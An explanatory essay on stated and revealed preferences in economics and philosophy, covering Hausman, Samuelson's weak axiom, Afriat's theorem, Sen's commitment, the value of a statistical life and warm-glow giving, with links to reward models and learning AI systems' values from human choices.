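# Stated and revealed preferences as evidence of what people value, and what this means for AI that learns human values from choices

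## What preference, choice, welfare and value mean

Economists have two main ways of finding out what people value. They can ask people in a survey or an interview, or they can look at what people do, such as what they buy, how they travel and which job they take. A preference inferred from what a person says is a stated preference, and one inferred from what a person chose is a revealed preference. The two often disagree. This now matters outside economics too, because developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human choices, ratings and instructions and want those systems to act on what people value.

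Suppose a shopper says in a survey that she would pay more for eggs from cage-free hens. At the supermarket, she buys cheaper eggs from caged hens. A few weeks later, she votes for a ban on cages in a state referendum. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) studied this mismatch between buying and voting in a laboratory, with real food and real money, in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Which of the shopper's three acts shows what she values?

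In ordinary speech, "what a person values" can mean what she ranks higher, what is good for her, what she thinks is right, or what she thinks the law should be. An economist who distrusts surveys would judge what she values by her purchase, because her own money was at stake, while a campaigner would judge it by her vote. Both assume that the phrase has only one meaning. We need a separate word for each meaning before we can say what an act is evidence of.

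A choice is an act, such as a shopper taking one carton and leaving another. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Welfare is how well a person's own life goes. A moral judgment is a view of what is right or good, whoever benefits, and a political judgment is a view of what rule or policy everyone should live under.

A person's preferences, choices, welfare and values can easily differ. If the shopper prefers the cage-free carton but wrongly believes the store has sold out of it, her choice doesn't match her preference. If she buys the expensive carton in a week when she needed the money for bus fares, she acts on her preference but is slightly worse off. She may think it wrong to keep hens in cages and buy the cheap eggs anyway, because the price mattered more to her that day. Someone who shares her moral judgment may still vote against the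 ban, because he thinks the law shouldn't decide which eggs other people eat. A neighbour who sees nothing wrong in buying a legal product may vote for the ban because he wants one standard for every farm.

### Preference as an overall ranking

The definition of preference used here comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman (2012) says in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that the word has at least four senses in everyday English. A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys it more. A politician who prefers one health policy to another judges it better, regardless of what she enjoys. A hiring rule that prefers some group gives its members a better chance. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she is choosing. Hausman argues that economists mostly use the word in the politician's sense, and that they should,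 provided the judgment takes into account every consideration the person finds relevant.

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation, and he explains each word in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). "Evaluation" means a ranking that influences choice. "Subjective" means that the person ranks the options as she understands them, so her beliefs about their properties and consequences matter. "Comparative" distinguishes a preference from a want, since a person can want both cartons and still prefer one to the other. "Total" means that everything that influences her choice, apart from her beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking.

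A preference is a "total" ranking because it takes account of everything that matters to the shopper. She has a partial ranking by price, which puts the cheap carton first, and another by the treatment of hens, which puts the other carton first. Her preference is how she ranks the cartons after considering these and any other concerns. Hausman insists on this because economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, and a ranking that left out her moral commitments would lead to wrong predictions whenever those commitments affected her choice. He does not require the ranking to be wise. It can rest on whim or ignorance, and she might abandon it if she thought about it for ten minutes.

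On this definition, the shopper may be more consistent than she seems. When she buys eggs, she chooses between a cheap carton and a more expensive one while everyone else's shopping stays the same. When she votes, she chooses between all egg farms giving up cages and none having to. She can prefer the cheap carton when shopping and the ban when voting without contradiction, because the options differ. Her survey answer and her purchase are harder to reconcile, because both concern paying more for better-kept hens. Perhaps she misjudged herself, wanted to look good to the interviewer, or had less money that week than she had imagined.

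Preference in this sense also differs from welfare. Hausman's example is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win the Senate while knowing that the result will not affect her own interests, or even that the other result would suit her better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out three competing views of what welfare consists in: material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, getting what one wishes for, or a state of mind such as happiness. Because people can wish for things out of ignorance, defenders of the second view usually count only idealised preferences, which AI Safety Book's *Preferences* defines as those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment.

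Even with this refinement, the wish view has trouble with people who care about more than themselves. The shopper's wishes about hens, justice and perhaps the habits of her church all influence what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no one can tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. A ranking that predicts her vote has to include things that do nothing for her own life, so it isn't a ranking of her own good alone. We therefore always need a further premise to infer from her choice that something is good for her.

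Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about belief. Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio, which he falsely believes is closed. Anyone who inferred preferences from behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that Tony prefers Pizza Bella Napoli.

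Some philosophers dispute this view. Johanna Thoma holds that economists can treat preferences simply as actual or hypothetical choices, and can build Tony's belief into the description of his options, so that he chose Bella Napoli from a menu of places he thought open. Hausman replies that the objects of choice are then no longer observable, because a bystander who sees two men walk through the same door can't tell whether they chose from the same options. That reply is hard to answer for anyone who has only behaviour to go on, since on either account the observer must find out what Tony believed. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) goes further and denies that economics needs an explicit definition of preference. That may be right for an economist fitting a demand curve, but it is harder to accept when someone wants to infer from the curve what is good for people, because whether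 the inference is valid depends on what "preference" means. Hausman does concede to Guala that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in a broader sense, as dispositions to choose, without having human states of mind.

### What people say and what they do

In a classic economic use of revealed preference, Daniel McFadden used data on trips that commuters had already made to predict demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it existed. Stated preferences fill gaps in such data. If a car dealer's only fast cars are also expensive and German, the dealer can't tell from sales records which of these features buyers want, but can survey people about whether they would buy a fast, cheap American car. The question about cage-free eggs is similar.

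*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence as inputs to an AI agent. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote a free-text prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. One agent received the choices, which are revealed-preference evidence, and another received only the prompt, which is a stated preference. Both agents then predicted what the same person would pick from 13 new pairs.

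Ellis and Huang also describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover. In Hausman's terms, the traveller stated a partial ranking, by price, but the agent treated it as total.

Stating a preference is also behaviour, so stated and revealed preferences are less distinct than the labels suggest. An observer can treat a survey answer as a report of what the respondent finds when she looks into her own mind, and ask whether it is true. The observer can also treat the answer as an act and ask why she gave it. She may, for example, have wanted to please the interviewer.

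Economists came to favour choices over self-reports partly because of problems with measurement. Earlier economists had explained decisions by the pleasure people expected from them. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further by proposing to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. This attitude lasted, and Easterlin quotes Victor Fuchs, president of the American Economic Association in 1995, as saying that economists generally do not concern themselves with a decision maker's inner thoughts.

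Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, looked for the evidence behind the maxim that one should believe only what people do, not what they say, and found it "meager". He traced it largely to a 1946 attack on interviews with businessmen and to studies from the 1950s and early 1960s, in which households' verbal forecasts of their finances did little to predict their purchases. Manski was writing mainly about expectations, and hypothetical choices have their own problems. Almås, Attanasio and Jervis (2023), in *Economics and Measurement*, grant that the wording and framing of questions about such choices can badly bias the answers. But they argue that economists who refuse to ask must instead assume what people believe and how much tastes differ, and that those assumptions can be just as doubtful. Since the 1990s, large surveys have increasingly asked people about their expectations, and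 economists have begun to combine the answers with data on choices.

### The logit choice rule

A ranking settles which option comes first, yet the same person buys different eggs on different days. To allow for this, economists turn the ranking into numbers and add chance. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option has a higher number. (Utility in this sense, as Hausman stresses, is nothing that anyone seeks or accumulates.) To each number the economist adds a random term, standing for influences that the data leave out, and supposes that the person takes whichever option has the higher total. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing A over B is

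P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where uA and uB are the utilities of the two options. This is the logit choice rule.

Suppose that on 100 trips to the supermarket the shopper takes the cheap carton, A, 73 times and the cage-free carton, B, 27 times. Solving the formula for the gap between uA and uB gives uA − uB = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A gap of 0 would mean an even split, a gap of 2 would mean she takes the cheap carton 88% of the time, and a gap of 3 would mean she takes it 95% of the time. If she took it every time, no finite gap would fit her choices.

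The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. That difference is measured relative to the size of the random term, so a gap of 1 could reflect a strong liking for the cheap carton in someone who wavers a lot, or a slight liking in someone who hardly wavers. The 73% also doesn't have to come from one person. In McFadden's models, as Manski describes them, a random sample of people with differing tastes each make one choice, so the percentage is a share of the population.

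AI developers use the same rule in a reward model, which is a model trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's answers. A rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. The rule, which the AI literature usually calls the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the rater picks the first. Training adjusts the model to make raters' actual picks more probable. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the probability of that pick is 73%, and the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31, so training changes the scores more.

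*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies this as the economist's binary logit, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) connects the same random-utility model to the training of ChatGPT. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Paul Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper launched the method, took their rule from work on choice that Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard published in the 1950s.

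An economist typically uses the utilities to explain or forecast behaviour, but a developer wants a score for the AI system to increase. An error in that score can then become an error in what the system does.

### Three ways to train an AI system from human data

Developers can train an AI system from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, for instance by driving a car or writing a model answer, and the system learns to imitate them. Alternatively, the developer can infer a reward function, a numerical score that the person seems to be trying to raise, and train the system to raise it. Inferring this score from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Comparisons are easier for people to provide. Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long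 before they can write the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to many comparisons and trains the system to produce answers that score well. Written instructions can shape these comparisons. OpenAI, for example, gave its raters pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. When a program can check an instruction, such as "respond in all lowercase", it can mark the answer that follows it as better without a rater. After training, each user's prompt is also a written instruction, from which the system must work out what the user would have chosen.

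## What a pattern of choices can and cannot prove about preferences

An economist who fits a logit model to purchases and a developer who fits a reward model to raters' picks both assume that a ranking lies behind the choices. Choices can partly test that assumption. The test goes back to Samuelson, who thought a ranking was as unobservable as an amount of pleasure. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis". He wanted to derive the theory's predictions about demand from conditions on purchases alone.

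### The weak axiom

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, economists say she has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she must never buy the second basket when she could afford the first.

Two shoppers, Ana and Ben, each have $10 a week to spend on eggs and bread. In week one, a carton of eggs costs $1 and a loaf costs $2. In week two, the prices swap.

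| | Bought in week 1 | Bought in week 2 | Week-2 basket at week-1 prices | Week-1 basket at week-2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 cartons, 4 loaves | 4 cartons, 2 loaves | $8 | $8 |
| Ben | 4 cartons, 3 loaves | 3 cartons, 4 loaves | $11 | $11 |

All four baskets cost $10 when Ana and Ben bought them. In week one, Ana could have bought 4 cartons and 2 loaves for $8, but she didn't buy that basket. In week two she bought it for $10, although her old one now cost only $8. She has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which breaks the weak axiom. If she likes having more, she can't have been indifferent between them either, because each week she could have bought the rejected basket and spent the remaining $2 on something extra.

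Ben's purchases are consistent, but only because they don't reveal how he ranks his two baskets. Each would have cost $11 in the week he bought the other, which was more than he spent, so he never turned either down.

Passing the test may therefore mean very little. If prices had stayed the same and only Ben's income had risen, he could have spent all his money any way he liked each week without breaking the axiom, because he could never have afforded the larger budget's basket on the smaller budget. An economist who reports that people chose consistently should also say how easily the data could have shown inconsistent choices.

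Failing the test shows only that no single ranking of egg-and-bread baskets produced both of Ana's purchases, not that she is irrational. Textbooks usually state only that preferences are complete and transitive, but Hausman points out that economists also rely on preferences staying stable while they collect the data. Ana's may have changed because her children, who like omelettes, came home in week two.

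People who value two options equally can also look inconsistent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which 138 people saw 50 menus of consumer goods and could pick more than one item from each. Most of them came close to maximising a utility function, with at least one genuine tie and typically more than three. If they had been limited to a single pick, someone who valued a mug and a pen equally might have chosen the mug one time and the pen the next, and the experimenter might have mistaken this for inconsistency.

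### Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom applies to only two purchases at a time, so it can miss a cycle in which someone buys A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and C when A is affordable. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a condition that rules out such cycles and showed that the resulting theory has the same implications for demand as the theory of rankings that Samuelson had wanted to replace.

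Economists only ever have a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved when a utility function can fit such a list. His theorem uses a version of the no-circles condition that allows ties. If a chain of revealed preferences runs from basket A to B, from B to C and so on, the buyer must not have bought the last basket when A cost strictly less. Some utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits all the purchases if and only if they meet this condition. A function fits if every purchase had the highest utility the buyer could afford.

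The theorem also comes with a recipe for building the function. Give each basket a utility, uA or uB, and give each purchase a positive number, λA or λB, for how much an extra dollar was worth to the buyer at the time. For every pair of purchases, these numbers must satisfy

uB − uA ≤ λA × (cost of B at A's prices − cost of A at A's prices)

and the same inequality with A and B exchanged. For Ana, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both ways. So her week-two basket must have a lower utility than her week-one basket, and her week-one basket must have a lower utility than her week-two basket. No numbers can do that. For Ben the bracket is 11 − 10 = 1 both ways, and many numbers will do.

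Many quite different functions will do, in fact. Write x for cartons and y for loaves, and let "min" mean the smaller of two numbers. Each of these functions fits both of Ben's purchases:

- min(x + 2y, 2x + y) gives both baskets a utility of 10, so Ben is indifferent between them.
- min(x + 2y + 1, 2x + y) gives the week-one basket 11 and the week-two basket 10.
- min(x + 2y, 2x + y + 1) gives the week-one basket 10 and the week-two basket 11.

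Ben prefers the first basket, or the second, or neither, and his receipts are the same. Purchases at other prices would rule out some of these functions, but never all except one, because any renumbering that keeps the order of the baskets fits just as well. (AI researchers meet a similar problem when they infer a reward function from behaviour.)

The function also contains no information about motive. Ben may like eggs, or he may be buying them for a neighbour who can't get to the shops. A list of purchases can't show the difference between sympathy and commitment, which Sen distinguished as two ways of taking other people into account.

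Consistent choices don't show that the buyer is better off. In *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, Schipper (2009) imagines a black box that selects x from the set {x, y}, and asks whether it has increased its welfare. He proves that a machine could reproduce any pattern of choices from a finite set of options. The machine only has to look up each menu in a list and print the answer. If consistent choices were enough to establish welfare, this lookup table would have welfare too. Someone could still think that some machines have welfare, but the reason would have to come from how they work inside, which their choices don't show.

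Samuelson meant his programme to rid economics of utility, but as Beck observes, it produced tools for constructing utility functions. Economists now fit a function to observed choices and use it to predict what people will choose from new sets of options. Even a function that fits perfectly can give wrong predictions if the economist has misunderstood what people were choosing between.

### Romeo's mistake

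Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously* quotes Hausman, who illustrates the problem with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb and takes poison because he thinks she is dead, but she has taken a potion and will soon wake. He could actually have eloped with her, and he chose to die. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet, which is absurd.

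The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. People choose the option they rank highest among those they believe they have.
2. They can be wrong about which options they have, or about what an option will lead to.
3. So people with opposite rankings can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ, as Vincent and Tony did at the pizzeria.
4. An observer who knows the choice but not the belief can't tell which ranking produced it.

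The second step is hard to deny. A strict behaviourist would reject the first, because it treats beliefs and rankings as causes of what people do. But rejecting it makes behaviour harder to predict. In another example, which Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes from this that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will wrongly predict what she does next.

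The economist Decancq isn't sure how much it matters in practice that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, since most applied work deals with situations in which beliefs are fixed. That is a fair point about some choices, but it is less convincing about financial markets. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Smith, 2015) describes a long-running dispute among economists over why stock returns are slightly predictable over the long run. Some think investors' willingness to bear risk rises and falls, and others think investors' expectations are irrational. The standard formula for the price of an asset is p = E[mx], the expected value of its payoff x multiplied by a factor m that depends on investors' utility. A change in price could come from m or from what investors expect of x, and economists can't tell which from price data alone. They need direct evidence about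 preferences or beliefs, such as a survey of what investors expect.

### Sen's last apple

A person can violate the weak axiom even when he knows exactly what his options are. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells Sen's best-known example, in which a guest leaves the last apple because other guests are present and he doesn't want to look greedy. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Adding a second apple therefore reverses his choice between an apple and nothing.

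The guest's aims have not changed, since he still likes apples and dislikes seeming greedy. What an act means can depend on what else was on offer, and people can care about that meaning. Adding an option may therefore change which of the other options suits them best, even though they want the same things as before. Sen calls this menu-dependence. He distinguishes the "culmination outcome", here having an apple, from the "comprehensive outcome", which also includes how the guest came to have it. The guest's ranking of comprehensive outcomes stays the same.

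An economist can make the guest's choices consistent by describing the options in more detail, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options. But Ana could also say that a loaf bought at $2 is a different thing from a loaf bought at $1, and her contradiction would disappear too. If every difference between two occasions makes the options different, no pattern of choices can violate the weak axiom. Someone has to decide which differences count, and that seems hard to do without some idea of what the guest cares about.

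Hausman illustrates the same difficulty with a choice of breakfast. A person may prefer bread to cereal when there is butter, and the reverse when there isn't. A ranking that never varied with the context would have to cover complete states of the world, with the butter, the person's appetite and everything else specified, and nobody has such a ranking. Hausman therefore treats independence from context as an idealisation, which is harmless when the differences left out don't affect the choice at hand. Before using the model, the economist has to find out whether they affect that person's choice.

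### Options people never had

A choice shows how a person ranks the option she took against the others she had. But sales records list only what people bought. If a commuter drives to work and no bus runs near her house, her driving is not evidence of whether she likes buses. An analyst who wrongly assumes there is a bus will conclude that she prefers the car.

People have preferences among outcomes they never get to choose between. Hausman gives elections and games as examples. A voter prefers one candidate to win, but no single voter chooses the winner. In a game where one player moves first, that move determines which outcomes the second player can choose among. The first player cares a great deal about which one the second player picks, but can't make that choice. A game theorist needs the first player's utilities for all of these outcomes, and they wouldn't exist if preferences were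 only choices.

One response is to count hypothetical choices, meaning what a person would choose if she had the option. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, and that doesn't show which he prefers. Predicting that he would take the toast means saying how he would act if he believed he faced that choice, and Hausman thinks such a disposition is already a state of mind. Similarly, how someone voted between two past candidates helps predict her next vote only as far as it is evidence of what she thinks about the new candidates' policies and personalities.

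### The case for leaving psychology out

Many economists hold that only choices can confirm or refute an economic model. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economic theorists, gave the boldest statement of this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They accept that psychology can inspire models, but deny that brain scans, interviews or other evidence apart from choices can test them. If a brain scan leads someone to a new theory that predicts new behaviour, they argue, economists can test the theory on choices, and the scan no longer matters. If the theory predicts no new behaviour, it adds nothing. They say that a person's aversion to risk, for example, can be found only through choices, not by a physical examination.

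This is a reasonable account of how to test a finished theory, but a weaker reason to ignore other evidence. In Smith's stock market case, if surveys of investors' expectations turned out to predict future prices, Gul and Pesendorfer could say that this is just a new prediction about behaviour, which economists can test in the usual way. But economists would still need the surveys to make the prediction, and that is most of what Gul and Pesendorfer's opponents were asking for. Smith grants that the two were right about the practical difficulty. Ten years after their essay, he couldn't think of much that neuroscience had contributed to economics.

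Gul and Pesendorfer's position on welfare is harder to defend. In a passage that Schipper quotes, they hold that one option is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it, given the opportunity. Romeo took poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, because he believed she was dead. By their definition the poison was better for him, unless opportunities include only those a person knows about, in which case the definition depends on belief after all. Gul and Pesendorfer also call it "social activism" to judge people's welfare by anything other than their choices. Smith answers that economists who rely only on choices make moral decisions too, for instance when they add up everyone's utility with equal weights instead of looking at whoever is worst off.

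In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes part of this position and defends the rest by building people's beliefs into the description of their options, an approach she calls "limited mentalism". Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for a good description. It must be consistent with what the person believes about the actions open to her, and it must include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. Under these conditions, Romeo's choice was between death and life without Juliet, and the guest's was between taking the last apple and leaving it. Economists can then study preferences without a theory of how the mind produces them.

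Thoma also argues that preferences in economic models couldn't be states of mind even if economists wanted them to be. A woman might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To treat these choices as consistent, a model must rank options such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". The woman never formed that ranking; she only liked coffee and, on the second day, worried about her nerves. Thoma concludes that the ranking describes the woman's behaviour and not her thoughts.

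Hausman replied in 2023 that Amy's behaviour is no more fine-grained than her thoughts. She drank coffee one day and tea another. An economist who has carefully recorded "coffee on quiet days" will still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because of a sore throat. Both accounts simplify, so simplification is no reason to prefer Thoma's. He adds that economists can't learn what people believe without assuming something about what they want. Even when Amy says she believes something, we have to assume she is trying to tell the truth.

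Beck attacks the second of Thoma's conditions. The description is supposed to mention that the apple is the last one but not that it is green, presumably because the guest cares whether it is the last one and doesn't care about its color. If so, the economist is using information about the guest's motives without saying so. A defender of Thoma could answer that an experimenter can find the relevant features by varying them, putting out one apple and then two, without asking why the guest behaves differently. That works for features that someone thought to vary, but anyone who wants to predict choices in new circumstances has to guess about the others.

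Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, allows that economists may want to explain choices by states of mind, but she would rather find the pattern in the choices first, for example which aspects of a product make people more likely to buy it, and then ask what they had in mind. This is because the descriptions that best fit people's behaviour may not be the ones they use in their own thinking, and a model that has to match both may match neither well. She expects the answer to involve partial evaluations of particular aspects more often than total rankings.

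This seems right for summarising behaviour that economists have already observed, and it matters little whether we call the summary a preference. The difference matters when they go beyond what they have observed. Beck imagines someone who observes Thoma's coffee drinker only on quiet days and gives coffee the higher utility every time. That fits everything she did on those days but is wrong about what makes her choose, and it will predict her choice wrongly on the morning of the next meeting. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists also can't see directly but treat as real because of what they explain.

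*Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (Lehtinen, 2013) concludes that choices are reliable evidence of preferences if we know people's beliefs and constraints reasonably well and if preferences include everything that motivates them. For practical purposes, this is the most useful conclusion, and governments rely on something like it when they put a price on safety.

### The value of a statistical life

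Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for jobs that carry an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year. Among 10,000 such workers, we would expect one extra death a year, and together they would receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which the workers trade money for small risks, scaled up to one expected death, so it isn't the amount any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

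The calculation depends on the risk that the workers believed they were taking, but analysts usually have only the accident statistics. If the workers accepted $1,000 for what they thought was an extra risk of 1 in 20,000, the value is $20 million. If they thought the extra risk was 1 in 5,000, the value is $5 million, even though the wages and the accident rate are the same.

The analyst must also know what other jobs the workers could have taken. A worker who takes the dangerous job shows only that an extra $1,000 was enough for her. She might have taken it for $300, which would make her own figure $3 million. If she stays in the safer job, we learn that $1,000 wasn't enough. The $10 million figure applies to a worker whom the extra pay only just persuades, and the analyst assumes that competition has set the extra pay at the amount that worker requires. The estimate also depends on the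 worker having had a real offer of a safer job. If she had no other offer, her choice shows nothing about how she values the risk. If her only other offer paid $20,000 less, her choice shows only that she values avoiding the risk at no more than $20,000, or $200 million per statistical life, which is too high a limit to be useful.

Even with a safer job available, the two jobs have to be otherwise alike. If $400 of the $1,000 makes up for night shifts, only $600 is payment for danger, and the value falls to $6 million. The job's purpose can also matter. A firefighter may accept a risk to rescue people and refuse the same risk, at the same pay, in a mine.

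The US Department of Transportation's official value of a statistical life has risen a great deal. Its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) records a value of $2.5 million in 1993, and its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives $9.6 million for analyses with a base year of 2015. During the Biden administration the department raised the figure to $11.6 million, according to the Institute for Safer Trucking's *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life*. At that value, a crash barrier expected to prevent two deaths has a benefit of $23.2 million. The department has drawn on newer research over time, and Putnam and Coes (2021), in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, explain that it also planned to adjust the figure every year for changes in prices and real incomes. The rise therefore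 doesn't mean that Americans have become four times as cautious.

Wages can't reveal what children would accept for a risk, because children don't take jobs. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency that regulates household products, adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Any value the agency uses for children has to come from what adults choose or say, and from a judgment about whether children should count the same.

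Economists can also estimate the value of a statistical life by survey, asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. In a survey, researchers can specify the risk and the alternative, which they have to assume in a wage study. But respondents may not grasp a probability as small as 1 in 10,000, and they don't have to pay. Survey estimates have generally been lower than wage estimates, whereas we would expect them to be higher if people were simply overstating what they would pay because the money was hypothetical. The gap doesn't by itself show that either estimate is wrong, because the two methods often measure different things. Wage studies cover employed people and accidents at work, while surveys may cover retired people and the risk of cancer or road crashes.

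## How different motives produce the same choice

An analyst who knows which options a person had, and what she believed about them, may still not know why she chose as she did. Suppose Carla gives $10 to a fundraiser for a children's hospital who knocks on her door. She may want sick children to get better care. She may enjoy giving, or think that people with her income have a duty to give. She may want a neighbour to see her give, or she may just want the fundraiser to leave.

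These motives imply different things about what she values. If she is concerned for the children, she should be just as pleased when someone else pays for their care. If she enjoys giving, a rich donor who made her gift unnecessary would spoil it for her. If she gives out of duty, she will stand by the gift even if it leaves her worse off. If she cares about her reputation, she wouldn't give in secret. And if she wants the fundraiser to leave, she would have preferred that he never came, and her gift is very little evidence of how much she values the hospital. In each case she preferred, all things considered, to hand over $10 with the fundraiser standing in front of her. We can't tell from that preference whether the visit did her any good, or whether she would give again next year by post.

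### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) divides motives into self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Under the definitions in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), Carla acts from narrow self-interest if she aims at her own welfare and it depends only on what she herself gets. She acts from sympathy if her welfare depends on how the children are doing. She acts from commitment if her reason has nothing to do with her own welfare, so that she would give even if it left her worse off. In Sen's example, you feel sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick, and you have a commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

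Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, thinks this conflates two cases. Carla might help the children and feel better as a result, or help them in order to feel better. Peacock also points out that sympathy need not involve action, since Carla can be glad that a child has recovered without having helped. A committed giver may feel good afterwards too. Peacock therefore argues that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason for the choice, not in the expected effect on the chooser's welfare. If that's right, even a perfect record of Carla's mood before and after the visit wouldn't establish why she gave.

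Sen criticized economics for giving each person a single ordering of options and using it to describe her choices, represent her interests and welfare, and summarize her view of what ought to be done. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his verdict that the purely economic man is "close to being a social moron". The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proposed giving each person two orderings, one personal and one ethical. Sen objected that this doesn't tell her which to follow when they conflict. He suggested that people also rank these orderings. For example, Carla might act on a fairly selfish ordering while judging that it would be better to act on a more generous one.

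Hausman agrees with Sen that commitment matters, but he sees no need for a second ranking to explain what Carla does, because her commitments already help shape her total ranking. Sen still gets much of what he wanted, since Hausman doesn't use that total ranking to measure her welfare.

Sen later went further. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, lists three assumptions that he found inside the economist's idea of self-interest:

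1. A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption.
2. Her only goal is her own welfare.
3. She chooses whatever best achieves her own goals.

Sympathy for the children violates the first assumption, and giving out of duty violates the second. Sen thought that commitment could violate even the third. For example, Carla might give because her church has agreed that every member will, even though the appeal's success isn't one of her goals. The philosopher Philip Pettit strongly objects. He accepts that commitments can modify a person's goals, but not that they can displace them. In his view, if Carla gives in order to do her share, then doing her share is her goal, whether or not she feels any desire to do it. Cudd tries to defend Sen's view by appealing to "tacit commitments", which are norms that regulate what people do without their consciously adopting them.

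Pettit's point about what it is to act for a reason seems right, but it doesn't help much with interpreting Carla's $10 gift. Helping the children and doing her share can both be her own goals, and they lead to different gifts once the church drops its agreement.

### Warm glow

Nobody can see a reason from the doorstep. In 1989 and 1990 the economist James Andreoni published a model in which some of these motives have different consequences for behaviour. He wrote the giver's utility as

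U(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that the charity receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares only about x and G. Someone who gives only for the "warm glow" cares about x and g, which means that she values having given, whatever the charity's total. An impure altruist cares about all three, so for her each dollar counts twice, once as part of the total and once as her own.

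The difference appears when other people give more. Here are three givers with made-up utility functions ("ln" is the natural logarithm):

| Others give | Pure altruist, x + 100 ln G | Warm glow only, x + 10 ln g | Impure altruist, x + 50 ln G + 5 ln g |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | gives $10 | gives $10 | gives $10 |
| $95 | gives $5 | gives $10 | gives $9.58 |
| $100 | gives nothing | gives $10 | gives $9.22 |

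An extra dollar to the charity is worth 100/G to the pure altruist, so she gives until the total reaches $100 and doesn't mind where the money comes from. When others give $5 more, she gives $5 less. The three givers behave identically in the first row, so an observer who saw only that row could not tell them apart.

The cut is exactly one for one here because an extra dollar of spending is always worth the same to these givers. Other pure altruists might cut back slightly less, since other people's gifts effectively make them better off and they may give away some of that gain. A stricter test removes the gain by taxing the giver. Suppose the government taxes Carla $5 and gives it to the hospital. If she was already giving at least $5, a pure altruist in her place would cut her gift by exactly $5, which would leave both her own spending and the hospital's funding unchanged. Economists who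 have tested this have mostly found that donors cut back by less than the full amount.

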